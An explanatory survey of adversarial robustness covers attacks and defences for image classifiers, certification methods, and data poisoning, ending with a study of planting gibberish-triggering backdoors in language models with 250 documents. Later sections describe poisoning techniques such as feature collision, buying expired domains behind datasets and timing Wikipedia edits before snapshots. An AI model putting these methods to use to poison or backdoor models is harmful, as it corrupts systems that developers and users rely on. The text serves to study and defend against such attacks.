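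Robust models also need to be larger. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks learned to give every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) explores whether a developer could train one large model adversarially and let users adapt it to new tasks with ordinary examples, so that they wouldn't have to repeat the adversarial training. The paper proves that this can work for a simplified type of network on artificial data, but doesn't establish whether it works for real networks.

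Mądry and colleagues describe a small min-max loss as a guarantee, since it would mean that no permitted change does much harm. That is true of the exact maximum, but training uses whatever PGD finds, and

loss at the change PGD finds ≤ loss at the worst permitted change.

Training reduces the left-hand side but guarantees nothing about the right-hand side, and the gap between them can be very large. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against the one-step attack, with a large ε, learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD worked much better, but their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy still fell from 50.0 to 45.8 per cent when they increased the attack from 7 steps to 20. Proving that no permitted change can alter a prediction requires different methods.

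A model trained to resist a permitted set of changes can still fail on changes outside it. The digit network, trained with ε = 0.3, lost accuracy sharply just beyond that limit. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report in *RobustBench* that an ordinary model correctly classified 74.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 images with simulated heavy fog, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0 and 38.8 per cent correctly. Fog is an unusually bad case, because adversarial training improves average accuracy across many kinds of corruption.

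### The best results so far

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for defended models. Its main test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes both gradient-based and query-only methods. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly under every attack tried. Croce and colleagues generally exclude defences that use randomness, have zero gradients, or run an optimisation for each prediction, because these features often obstruct gradient attacks without making the model much more robust.

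The leading results in late 2026, with earlier ones for comparison, are as follows. All the attacks use the ℓ∞ norm.

| Images and limit | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| | Leading entry from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| | Best in late 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0% |
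| | Entry from 2019 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| | Best in late 2026 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Both records are older than they look. The CIFAR-10 leader dates from 2024, and its developers added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. The ImageNet leader's paper first appeared in December 2023. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that no model on the leaderboard is newer than 2024, so there may be better methods that nobody has submitted.

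Models have become more robust since 2017, but the best CIFAR-10 model still fails on more than a quarter of test images when they are changed in ways people barely notice, even though the task has only ten classes. Its accuracy under attack, 73.71 per cent, is an upper limit because a new attack can lower it. This happened to the second-placed model, MeanSparse, which scored 75.28 per cent against AutoAttack alone, enough for first place, but 73.10 per cent against an attack adapted to its design. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest known figure, whereas Bunzel uses only the AutoAttack figures and so names MeanSparse as the most robust.

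### The price in accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without giving a comparable figure for an ordinary model. Bunzel calculated the difference for 186 models on RobustBench. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, the robust models lost an average of 7.6 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet under the ℓ∞ limits in the table. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, they lost 17.5 points. About half of these comparisons use a similar architecture because Bunzel found no published figure for the exact one, but all the ImageNet comparisons use the same architecture.

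The accuracy lost to a defence depends on which undefended model is the baseline. The best robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard is only 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary model listed there, but 5.8 points less accurate than the best ordinary model anywhere, which reaches 99.5 per cent. The baseline therefore affects when the defence is worth having. If all errors matter equally, every attack stays within ε, and the undefended model always fails under attack, the robust model makes fewer errors overall than the weaker baseline once about 1.5 per cent of inputs are attacks, and fewer than the stronger baseline once about 7 per cent are.

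Researchers disagree about whether the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a 2019 theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues that found the trade-off to be inherent, and *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* finds that adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even with unlimited data. Both results concern simplified mathematical settings. People recognise photographs accurately, and tiny changes do not mislead them, which suggests that the trade-off is not inherent to classifying photographs. MixedNUTS narrows the trade-off by combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one. It reaches 95.19 per cent clean accuracy and 69.71 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. It is slightly more accurate on clean images than the ordinary model in the table, though it uses larger networks and more training data.

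A model whose output is stable within ε can still make many mistakes that people would not make. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, one choosing "lion", for example, and the other "race car". They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each model agreed with the people between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time, but the two had to average 50 per cent because they always gave opposite answers. Seventeen other robust models, which had not been used to make the images, provide a more informative comparison. They matched people's choices 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people matched one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

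### Detecting attacks instead

Because labelling altered images correctly is so hard, many researchers have tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten such detectors and found that many failed even against attackers who did not know the detector was there.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked. Suppose a detector is robust on an image x up to distance ε. This means that it labels x correctly and that, for every altered version within ε, it either gives the correct label or rejects the input. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to ε/2. Given an altered image x′ within ε/2 of x, the classifier works like this:

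1. Run the detector on x′. If it gives a label, use that label, which must be correct because x′ is within ε of x.
2. If the detector rejects x′, search all the inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and use the label it gives there.

The search must succeed because the detector accepts the original x, which is within ε/2 of x′. If the search finds a different input first, that input is also within ε/2 of x′ and therefore within ε of x, where the detector never gives a wrong label. The argument resembles the standard result that an error-correcting code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

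The proof does not limit how much computation the classifier may use. For a deep network, the search in the second step is generally intractable, so nobody could use this classifier in practice. A good detector could therefore exist even if no usable classifier were equally robust. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use extra computation at prediction time to improve robustness, and that the limiting factor seems to be data. Adversarial training can already reach 100 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but its robust accuracy is lower on new images. Tramèr acknowledges that this is evidence rather than proof.

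The result is most useful as a check on published claims. Tramèr worked out what the claims for 14 detectors implied about robust classification, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One paper claimed 75 per cent robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector against ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75 per cent at 1.45. The best existing classifier achieved 30 per cent at that distance. Another detector was said to withstand changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest example of a different digit, so an attacker could have turned one into the other. Either the researchers had made an unrecognised breakthrough in classification, or their attacks were too weak. Most of them had tested only fixed attacks that took no account of the detector.

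The proven robust accuracy of detectors almost exactly matches that of classifiers at half the perturbation size. In Tramèr's comparison on CIFAR-10, the best proven classifier had 39 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255, and the best proven detector had 37 per cent at 8/255. The argument linking the two tasks does not extend to stickers, because the usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not satisfy the triangle inequality, which the proof requires.

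## Proofs that a small change cannot alter a prediction

The robust accuracy figures on RobustBench are upper limits. A certificate sets a limit from below. It is a proof, for one model f, one input x and one bound ε, that every input within the bound gets the same label:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and that also have a certificate for ε. For any one model,

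certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the best known attack.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a model can be robust or certifiable without being both. A network may be very hard to fool even though there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, because a simple formula gives the distance from any input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be so small that the classifier is easy to fool.

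### Following intervals through a network

The simplest way to certify a network is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of values that the attacker's limit allows for each input, then computes a range that must contain each later value in the network.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one score:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.3

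The network blocks the input if s is positive and allows it otherwise. For the input (0.5, 0.4), h₁ is 0.9, h₂ is 0.1 and s is 0.5, so the network blocks it. Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1:

1. x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.7 and 1.1. The smallest value of x₁ − x₂ combines the smallest x₁ with the largest x₂, so the difference lies between −0.1 and 0.3.
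3. Replacing negative values with zero puts h₁ between 0.7 and 1.1, and h₂ between 0 and 0.3.
4. The lowest possible score is 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the highest is 1.1 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.8.

The score cannot fall to zero, so no change of up to 0.1 gets this input past the filter. If the attacker can change each input by up to 0.2, the same steps put the score between −0.3 and 1.0. That range includes zero, so the method cannot determine whether such a change would get the input past the filter.

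In fact no attack exists at 0.2. The figure of −0.3 combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.3, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.7, and x₁ cannot have both values. Interval propagation does not account for the inputs that the two neurons share. In a deep network, the resulting error can grow from layer to layer until the final range is too wide to prove anything.

### Tighter bounds and complete verifiers

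A linear relaxation reduces the slack by writing the score as a formula in the original inputs, so that x₁ has the same value wherever it appears. The obstacle is max(0, z), which has a kink at zero. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, a straight line can stand in for it:

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With changes of up to 0.15, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.4, so h₂ is at most ⅔(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2). The sum x₁ + x₂ is always positive and needs no approximation. Substituting both into the score gives

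s ≥ ⅓x₁ + 1⅔x₂ − 0.433.

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.35 and x₂ = 0.25, where it equals 0.10. The relaxation therefore certifies the input, whereas intervals alone would give a lowest score of −0.10.

At 0.2 the relaxation also fails, with a lowest score of −0.05. A complete verifier then splits the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. If x₁ − x₂ is positive or zero, the score is exactly 2x₂ − 0.3, which is at least 0.1. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₂ is zero and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.3, which is at least 0.2. The score is positive in both cases, so the input is safe.

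The lowest score that each method gives for the example is:

| Largest change to each input | Intervals | Linear relaxation | Splitting into cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | −0.70 | −0.35 | −0.10 |

In the last row the attack is real: the network gives the input (0.5, 0.1) a score of −0.1 and allows it.

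Given enough time, a complete verifier returns either a proof or a counterexample. Incomplete methods sometimes return "unknown". Complete verification can be slow because each neuron whose sign is undecided can double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons can produce more than a quadrillion cases. Brau and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that complete verification of common networks is NP-complete, which makes it very unlikely that any method is fast on every network.

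### What verifiers can handle

Verifiers compete every year in VNN-COMP, where the organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen tools took part the following year, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

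| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 89.0% |
| Hard cases from networks trained for certification | not listed | 60 | 63.3% |

A problem counts as solved when the tool finds either a proof or a counterexample. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN found 127 proofs and 33 counterexamples. The people who set these problems had removed the ones that a basic relaxation could prove, so the tool would do better on randomly chosen images.

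SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, tries PGD first and then linear relaxations, with no splitting. It proved 544 properties in the main track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The gap gives some idea of how much splitting helps, though part of it comes from hardware and from the types of network each tool could read.

The largest network in the contest was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The contest included only 18 problems for it, some of which let the attacker change just one pixel. The vision transformers share their basic design with language models, but they had about 70,000 parameters, while current language models have billions. The transformers were this small because their proposers had cut the number of layers to make them easier to verify.

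Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner's single error came on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they catch a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. They eventually want every tool to output a proof that separate software can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers, so an input very close to the decision boundary may get a different label from the one the verifier proved.

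### Training networks for certification

Developers can make proofs easier by including the bounds in training. Adversarial training uses the loss at the change that PGD finds. Certified training can use the loss computed from interval bounds instead:

loss at the worst permitted change ≤ loss computed from the bounds.

Reducing the right-hand side therefore limits the worst case, but it also requires the network to keep its intervals narrow, which restricts what it can learn. Many recent methods mix the two losses.

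Even networks trained this way take a lot of computing to verify. For the hard cases in VNN-COMP, Kaulen trained six networks and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 runs, using about 35 days of computing without an answer. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 2/255, the standard network had 66.04 per cent certified accuracy and a wider one had 60.28 per cent. These figures don't show which network is more robust, because verification timed out on 14.33 per cent of images for the wider network and 6.58 per cent for the standard one. The wider network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 75 per cent, slightly above the standard network's highest possible figure.

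### Randomized smoothing

Another approach, randomized smoothing, works without analysing the network. It builds a new classifier g around any classifier f. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs f on the result, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and returns the most common label.

The method works because a small shift in x barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so it can't change the votes much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much. With two classes, the argument runs as follows:

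1. Let pA be the probability that f gives label A to a noisy copy of x. An attacker who changes x by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
2. Of all the classifiers that give label A with probability pA around x, one loses the most votes under this shift. It is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to δ.
3. Along the direction of δ, the noise follows an ordinary bell curve. For label A to have probability pA, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(pA) away from x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left.
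4. The shift brings the boundary closer by ‖δ‖. Label A keeps more than half the votes as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA).

The real f cannot do worse than the classifier in step 2, so the result holds for any network. With more than two classes, let pB be the probability of the second most likely label. The certified radius, measured in the ℓ2 norm, is then

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

For example, suppose σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16. An ℓ2 change of 1 can turn one colour value from zero to full brightness, or alter 1,000 values by about 8 steps out of 255 each.

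Cohen and colleagues also proved that pA and pB alone cannot guarantee a radius larger than R, because the linear classifier in step 2 would fail just beyond R. A proof that used more information about f might guarantee a larger radius.

In practice nobody can compute pA exactly, so the defender estimates it from samples and accepts a small probability α that the certificate is wrong. This limits the radius even when every sample agrees. If pA were below α^(1/n), the chance of n identical votes would be less than α. With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, the defender can therefore conclude only that

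pA ≥ 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993.

Applying Φ⁻¹ to that number gives about 3.81, so R can be at most 0.5 × 3.81 ≈ 1.9. Ten times as many samples would raise this cap only to about 2.2. More noise would also raise it, but would make the picture harder for f to classify. With α = 0.001, up to one in every 1,000 certificates can be expected to be wrong.

Cohen and colleagues used this method to certify full-size ImageNet classifiers, which no other certified defence could do at the time. On a sample of 500 test images, certified accuracy was 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5, 37 per cent at 1.0 and 12 per cent at 3.0. Each certificate took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer samples. With 100 samples it took 0.15 seconds, but g gave no label for 12 per cent of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this by making a change smaller than R that brings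 the vote close to even. The system would not give a different label but might give none, which is an attack on availability.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies the same idea to the labels of training examples, adding noise to them instead of to the pixels.

### Lipschitz bounds

A function's Lipschitz constant L is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. If a classifier with a single score s has a known L, an attacker needs a change of at least |s|/L to bring the score to zero. With several classes and the ℓ2 norm, the certified radius is

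(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

This certificate involves no sampling, and a single run of the network is enough to compute it.

Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper limit on L for the whole network. In the two-neuron example, the hidden layer and the output layer each have a constant of √2, and max(0, z) has a constant of 1, so L is at most 2. Dividing the score of 0.5 by 2 gives a radius of 0.25, which is exactly the distance to the nearest input that changes the prediction.

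The result is exact because the two rows of hidden weights, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular and equally long, and the output weights happen to suit them. In an ordinary trained network, the product usually overestimates L by so much that the certificates cover only tiny changes. Designers therefore build networks in which each layer has a constant of at most 1, often with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve distances.

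Such networks used to have mostly no more than 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found a way to keep the matrices orthogonal during training with less computation, and replaced convolutions with shifts of the image features. They trained networks with one to two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8 per cent over earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 radius of 1. They also report the best certified accuracy of this kind on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The networks leave out attention, a central component of language models, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

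### How certified accuracy compares

The best results for the networks that Kaulen trained for VNN-COMP 2026, which Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art, are shown here with the smoothed ImageNet classifiers of 2019:

| Images | Bound | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Certified training, 2026 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Certified training, 2026 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
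| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | Certified training, 2026 | 41.89% | 28.35% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | Smoothing, 2019 | 67% | 49% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | Smoothing, 2019 | 57% | 37% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best adversarially trained model on RobustBench has 93.68 per cent clean accuracy and 73.71 per cent robust accuracy. An owner who requires proof therefore loses about 36 points of clean accuracy and gets a guarantee for roughly half as many images as the adversarially trained model classifies correctly under attack.

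The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 rows are not directly comparable. An ImageNet picture usually has 150,528 colour values, so an ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 covers an equal change to all of them only if that change is below 0.5/√150,528 ≈ 0.0013. This is about a third of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

### What a certificate secures

*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague et al., 2025) argues that people often misread certificates. The certified radius is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest input that the model labels differently, and that different label may be the correct one. Researchers tend to describe the radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is true only if the prediction is correct and the input is clean.

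The simplest example is a classifier that ignores its input and gives the same label with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5 and two classes, the smoothing formula gives every input a certified radius of about 0.34. All these certificates are valid, even though the classifier is useless.

The problem matters in deployment because the owner sees only what the attacker submits. Suppose the photo service receives a picture that its filter allows, with a certified radius of 1. If the uploader altered the original by less than 1, the filter would have allowed the original too, so the alteration didn't change the decision. But the uploader may have altered it by 2. The certificate cannot rule that out, and the owner cannot check without the original.

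Researchers measure certified accuracy on clean test images with known labels. A figure of 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5 means that no attacker limited to changes of that size can succeed on 49 of every 100 test images. This offers little protection against the troll, who can search the other 51 for an image that can be attacked.

### Attacks on certified models

Certificates can help attackers directly. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses the certified radius to choose its steps. No input inside the radius gets a different label, so the attack jumps past its edge. Once it finds a misclassified input, it uses the certificate there to shrink the change, since any step towards the original that stays within the new radius keeps the wrong label.

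The test of the new attack on smoothed classifiers assumed an attacker who could compute gradients and knew the noise level. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the attack succeeded on 91 per cent of images with a median change of 0.83. PGD succeeded on 92 per cent with a median of 0.92 and took four times as long. The comparison on ImageNet is less clear because the new attack had a smaller median change, 1.14 against 2.05 for PGD, but succeeded on only 63 per cent of images, against 82 per cent for PGD. Each median covers only the images on which that attack succeeded, so the new attack's median may leave out some harder images that PGD's includes.

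All the certificates remained valid, because the successful changes were larger than the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues nevertheless recommend that owners release only the label, without the certificate or the class probabilities from which an attacker could work it out. This would slow down an attacker who can only send queries, but it would not hinder one who has the model and can compute the certificates, so under Kerckhoffs' principle an owner should not rely on it.

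An attacker can also try to get a wrong label with a large certificate, which might reassure an owner who treats the radius as a measure of confidence. Ghiasi and colleagues did this in 2020 with large changes to an image. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*, did it with smaller ones. Their attack, GhostCert, finds the parts of an image that matter most to the classifier and changes only those, using PGD on many noisy copies at once. The attacker knows the weights and the noise level.

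For each setting, Vo and colleagues took 100 ImageNet pictures that the defended model had classified correctly and certified. Against an ensemble of three smoothed networks with σ = 0.25, GhostCert caused a wrong label on nearly all the pictures, and the 2020 attack did so on about 40 per cent. When the attacker had to obtain one particular wrong label with a certificate, GhostCert succeeded on over 80 per cent and the 2020 attack on just over 20 per cent. GhostCert also worked against DensePure, which removes noise from each copy before classifying it. With σ = 0.25, GhostCert's success rate there ranged from 30 to 100 per cent, depending on the size of the change.

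One of their examples shows how this can happen without any certificate being false. The original picture had a certified radius of 0.40. GhostCert changed it by 4, and the altered picture got a wrong label with a radius of 1.23. Both certificates are true because each picture lies far outside the other's certified radius. An owner who compared only the radii would have trusted the altered picture more.

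Vo and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible. In their user study, participants compared GhostCert's pictures with those from the 2020 attack and chose GhostCert's as more natural between 58 and 74 per cent of the time. This does not show that people would fail to notice a difference from the original.

With σ = 0.5 and changes of size 2, weaker targeted attacks still made a single smoothed network decline to answer for 84 per cent of the pictures.

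### The case for certificates

A valid certificate guarantees that a model's label will not change within a given radius, and none of these attacks violated that guarantee. Cohen and colleagues turned to certificates because so many defences had seemed to work until someone designed a stronger attack. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) likewise defends certification as a way out of the "cat-and-mouse game" between attackers and defenders. A new attack cannot invalidate a correct proof, whereas one did lower MeanSparse's score on RobustBench.

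Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee can still improve security, but they worry that owners will hear the word "guarantee", overlook the conditions and neglect other protection. They call the likely result "security theatre". They are objecting to how people present and use certificates, not to the mathematics. If an attacker cannot exceed the bound, a certificate on a correctly labelled input ensures that the attacker cannot change the prediction to a wrong one, but few of the attackers described earlier face such a limit.

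The 2023 defence paper also argues that certification need not reduce accuracy. Under mild assumptions about the data, some function with a bounded Lipschitz constant is both perfectly accurate and robust. The proof does not show how to train such a function, and at 8/255 the best certified CIFAR-10 network in the table still mislabels more than 40 per cent of unaltered pictures.

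## Poisoning: changing what a model learns from

In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data, or the model itself, before the owner puts the model into use. A certificate against evasion takes the model's weights as given, so if an attacker has influenced those weights, a verifier may correctly prove that no small change to the input can alter a label the attacker chose.

### What the attacker controls and what the owner sees

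NIST divides poisoning into availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning. An availability attack makes the model bad at its ordinary work. The attacker chooses the poisoned data so that the trained weights θ give a high value of

E[ loss(θ, x, y) ]

on ordinary inputs, for instance by flipping many labels. The owner will probably notice, because accuracy falls on any clean test set.

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to mislabel particular unaltered inputs, such as one photo that the photo service's filter would otherwise block. A test set is unlikely to contain that photo, so the model's accuracy looks normal.

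A backdoor attack covers every input that carries a trigger. Let x ⊕ T be the input x with the trigger T added, and let y* be the label that the attacker wants. As *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) defines it, the aim is a low value of

E[ loss(θ, x ⊕ T, y*) ].

The attacker also wants the ordinary loss to stay low, so the owner suspects nothing. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes BadNets as the landmark study. The poisoned models in BadNets behaved normally on clean inputs but reliably mislabelled inputs with the trigger. Test accuracy does not reveal this, so researchers also report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label.

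An attacker who cannot choose labels, such as the photo service's contributor, needs a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example has the label a careful person would give it. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the weights, or the updates to them, rather than the training examples.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the owner sees |
|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Many examples or labels | Low accuracy |
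| Targeted poisoning | A few examples | Normal accuracy, with errors on the chosen inputs |
| Backdoor with changed labels | Some examples and their labels, and usually later inputs | Normal accuracy, and wrong labels if anyone checks |
| Clean-label backdoor | Some examples but not their labels, and usually later inputs | Normal accuracy and correct labels |
| Model poisoning | The weights, or updates to them | Often normal accuracy and clean data |

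### How a model learns a trigger

A linear spam filter shows how a trigger takes hold. This one converts its score s into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For each training message, it changes the weight of every word in the message by

η(y − p),

where η is the step size and y is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. The attacker inserts ordinary spam messages with the label "legitimate" and adds the same invented word to each one.

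Suppose a typical spam message scores 4, so that p is 0.98. Each poisoned message lowers the weights of all its words, including "free". Genuine spam that contains "free" raises that weight again, but no other messages contain the invented word, so its weight keeps falling. If the other weights stay roughly where they were and η is 0.1, about 50 poisoned messages bring the invented word's weight down to −4. Adding the word to a typical spam message then lowers the message's score to 0, and a few more poisoned messages will let the spam through.

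The number 50 doesn't depend on how much genuine mail the filter learns from. The filter's accuracy on genuine mail stays about the same, because the invented word never appears there. A deep network spreads what it learns about a trigger over weights that also serve other purposes, rather than storing it in a single weight, so further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor.

The same formula explains why clean-label backdoors are harder to plant. In these attacks, according to *NT-ML* (2025), the attacker adds the trigger to examples that already belong to the desired class. The photo service's contributor would submit harmless photos with a small mark in the corner, and the moderators would correctly label them "allowed". But the filter can already recognise a harmless photo from its content, so its prediction is close to the label, y − p is close to zero, and it learns little about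 the mark. *NT-ML* reports that clean-label attacks are stealthier but succeed less often.

Attackers can do better by altering the images more cleverly. In feature collision, a targeted attack, the attacker starts from a harmless image b and looks for a poisoned image x that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

Here t is the image the attacker wants to get past the filter, φ gives the values the network computes just before it chooses a label, and β sets the balance between the two terms. A moderator correctly labels x "allowed" because it looks like b, but φ(x) is so close to φ(t) that training the network to allow x also makes it allow t. *SAGE* (2026) describes two related attacks. One surrounds the target with several poisoned images, and the other picks images whose training gradients match those that would produce the attacker's error.

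These methods need more computation and usually require knowledge of the model or a good substitute for it (*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, 2025). Their success also depends heavily on the network and the training settings.

### Buying and editing training data

For years, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could get examples into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker could do that without guessing which web pages a developer would collect.

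Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, because storing the pictures would be expensive and could raise copyright or privacy problems. Each developer therefore downloads the pictures separately. When a domain name on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures from the old addresses. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" shows that an attacker could control at least 0.01 per cent of the pictures in each of ten such datasets for no more than $60 a year.

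To find out whether people still downloaded the datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each one and logged the requests, serving only error messages in reply. They counted a visitor as a downloader only if it requested at least 90 per cent of the pictures they controlled and at least half of its requests to their domains were for those pictures. By this count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

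They tested the effect on a local copy of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned pictures. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, choosing ones whose captions already suited the attack because the attacker could not change captions. A model trained on the result gave the targeted image the label the attacker wanted 60 per cent of the time. A similar attack made a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe more than 90 per cent of the time.

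Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on periodic snapshots of it. A program takes these snapshots on a published schedule and copies the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when it will copy a given article. Editors remove most vandalism quickly, but a false edit made just before the article is copied stays in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English articles this way, and a median of 8.2 per cent across other languages. They made no edits to test this, and their estimate leaves out the bans and rate limits that would stop many attempts.

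They also looked for signs that someone had already used the domain attack. In one dataset, they found a single domain that had changed both its owner and its pictures, and it belonged to a reseller showing advertisements. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M, though they could check only some of its domains by hand.

### The 250-document study

If a language model is trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), even 0.01 per cent of its training text is 26 million tokens. Researchers mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the text or only a fixed number of documents (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025).

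The poisoned documents were meant to train the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens.

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total. They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger counted as a working backdoor.

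One hundred documents were not enough, but with 250 the attack worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Souly and colleagues suggest that bigger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text. Another possible reason, illustrated by the spam filter, is that clean text without the trigger does little to undo what the model has learned about the trigger.

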